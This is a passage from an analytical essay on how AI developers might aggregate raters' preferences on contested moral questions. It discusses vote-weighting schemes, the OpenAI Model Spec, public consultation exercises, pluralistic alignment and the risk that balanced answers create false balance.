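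Someone who thinks narrow majorities mean little will not mind this result, because to them a 55 to 45 win does not show that the balanced answer is better. But they should find it odd that comparisons with a third answer, "against", decide between the balanced answer and "for". The identity transform also discounts narrow wins, and here it produces a tie, with the model giving the balanced answer and "for" 42 per cent of the time each and "against" 16 per cent.

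### Weighting votes by stakes

Some people on the losing side of a contested question lose more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes would, for example, give more weight to the people whom the law on assisted dying affects most, including terminally ill patients who want the option and disabled people who fear pressure to use it.

Suppose ten of the 100 people have five times as much at stake as everyone else, and eight of them rank "against" first while two rank "for" first. If each of the ten casts five votes, "against" beats "for" by 80 to 60 and the balanced answer by 74 to 66, so the extra votes make "against" the Condorcet winner.

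But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights depend on which two options are being compared. The ten may have less at stake in a choice between a balanced answer and a one-sided one than in a choice between "for" and "against". If each of them casts three votes instead of five when the balanced answer is an option, the balanced answer beats "against" by 62 to 58 and "for" by 71 to 49. The winner therefore depends on estimates of people's stakes that a developer would struggle to defend.

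It is also unclear how much the ten people have at stake in a chatbot's answer. They have a great deal at stake in the law, but the answer does not make the law, and the user who reads it may have no connection with them. Their stake depends on how much such answers influence voters and legislators, which is hard to measure.

A developer might instead vary the rule by topic, letting any majority decide questions of style but requiring broad agreement on moral questions. The principle of proportional power doesn't support this, because if everyone's stake in a question doubles, each person's share of the power stays the same. The better argument for caution is that mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high.

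### What developers' policies say

Developers also write policies for contested topics. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, told the assistant to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources fairly and to take no editorial stance. Its sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives the arguments for doing so based on public services and fairness, then the risks to investment and growth. Under this policy, a view must be significant and supported by reliable sources, but it does not need any particular share of the vote.

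Users could still ask for a one-sided essay, and companies building on the model could instruct it to take a side. When a user insists that the assistant choose, one approved answer is for it to say that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which is close to a lottery. The document also rejected the idea that silence is neutral, because refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Critics similarly complain that supermajority rules favour the status quo.

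OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so that a user can see when the model has changed its stance. It adds that a more intelligent model would still need such rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Spec organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. 林 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what a user prefers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the new version is similar to the old in philosophy and practice,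 and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also favours balanced information on political questions and discourages unrequested opinions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

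Models do not always follow their developers' published policies. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

A policy of preferring balanced answers on contested topics can make the transform less important. If raters follow it, the balanced answer may win 90 per cent of the votes instead of 55, and every transform will favour it strongly. Those votes would reflect the policy more than the raters' own values. Whoever writes the policy must then decide how to combine people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about written constitutions, which are themselves produced by combining people's views about principles.

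### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write these policies. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four answers to prompts on subjective topics and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average, and the disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

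An average agreement of 80 per cent can hide an even split on contested prompts. For example, the average would be 80 per cent if 95 per cent of people agreed with the model on two thirds of the prompts and only 50 per cent agreed on the contested third.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. Researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec, and an internal review decided which to adopt without using a fixed percentage of support. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version included improvements from this exercise. The reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see when judging one prompt at a time, such as large-scale political persuasion. Such risks are a good reason not to let votes on single answers decide a policy, but internal review leaves the final decision with the company.

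OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone when participants disagree, and suggests that future work could define several defaults. The exercise therefore shows how a developer can act when participants agree, but provides little guidance on contested questions.

Agreement thresholds can also take account of who agrees. Polis, an online consultation platform that Anthropic used for a public exercise in 2023, groups participants by how they vote and can score a statement by multiplying the shares who agree in each group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If everyone in one group and 20 per cent of the other accept a statement, it has 60 per cent support overall and a score of 0.20. If 60 per cent of each group accept it, the score is 0.36. The statement would meet a simple 60 per cent threshold in both cases. The group score better fits the aim of protecting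 a losing side, though it depends on how the platform draws the groups.

### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* try to make one system reflect several perspectives. Kim and colleagues list approaches that combine several models, condition a model on stated beliefs, or let users steer it. Other approaches maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. In the example, this would favour the balanced answer if both camps valued it well above their opponents' case.

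Kim and colleagues point out that these methods generally require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to, and developers often lack this information. Their own method, described earlier, uses pairwise votes instead, but it had mixed results when they used it to train a language model. An and Du still list pluralistic aggregation as an open problem, and warn that properties such as proportionality can be fragile when a system learns them from data.

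Letting users steer the model avoids some conflicts, because supporters and opponents of assisted dying can each ask for the case they want. It doesn't settle what the model should do when a user hasn't asked for a side. A model that inferred each user's politics and answered to match would satisfy more people, but it would keep them from hearing the other side. OpenAI's policy guards against this by requiring an explicit instruction.

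### The case against balance

A balanced answer can mislead when the facts are settled. Suppose the 100 ballots in the example had been about whether a vaccine causes a disease, and it does not. The balanced answer would still beat both of the others, and the step and logit transforms would train the model to present a false claim as one side of an open debate. The ballots would be the same as in the assisted dying case, so a developer must decide on other grounds whether balance is appropriate.

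The October 2025 Model Spec tried to prevent this by requiring a plain answer where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. In harder cases, deciding whether an opposing view is valid is itself a value judgment. Many people once regarded slavery as a question with two respectable sides, and a model trained to balance the opinions of that time would have presented both.

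The Spec's examples involve such judgments. In one, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer is an enthusiastic yes, and an answer that dwells on the country's failings counts as a violation. Someone who thinks the holiday glosses over injustice might call that question contested. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* similarly objects that OpenAI cannot separate "important context" from controversy.

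Measuring balance raises the same difficulty. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes an OpenAI study that checked whether models expressed personal political opinions, amplified users' emotional language or covered only one side. It objects that the company never defined bias. A model could pass all three checks and still favour one side through its choice of two positions to present.

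A developer could let the public decide which questions are contested, for example by treating a question as settled when 90 per cent of people agree. But agreement varies between countries and over time, and a large majority can be wrong about a fact. The developer would also have to choose whose votes to count and how large a majority is enough, which are choices the vote was supposed to settle.
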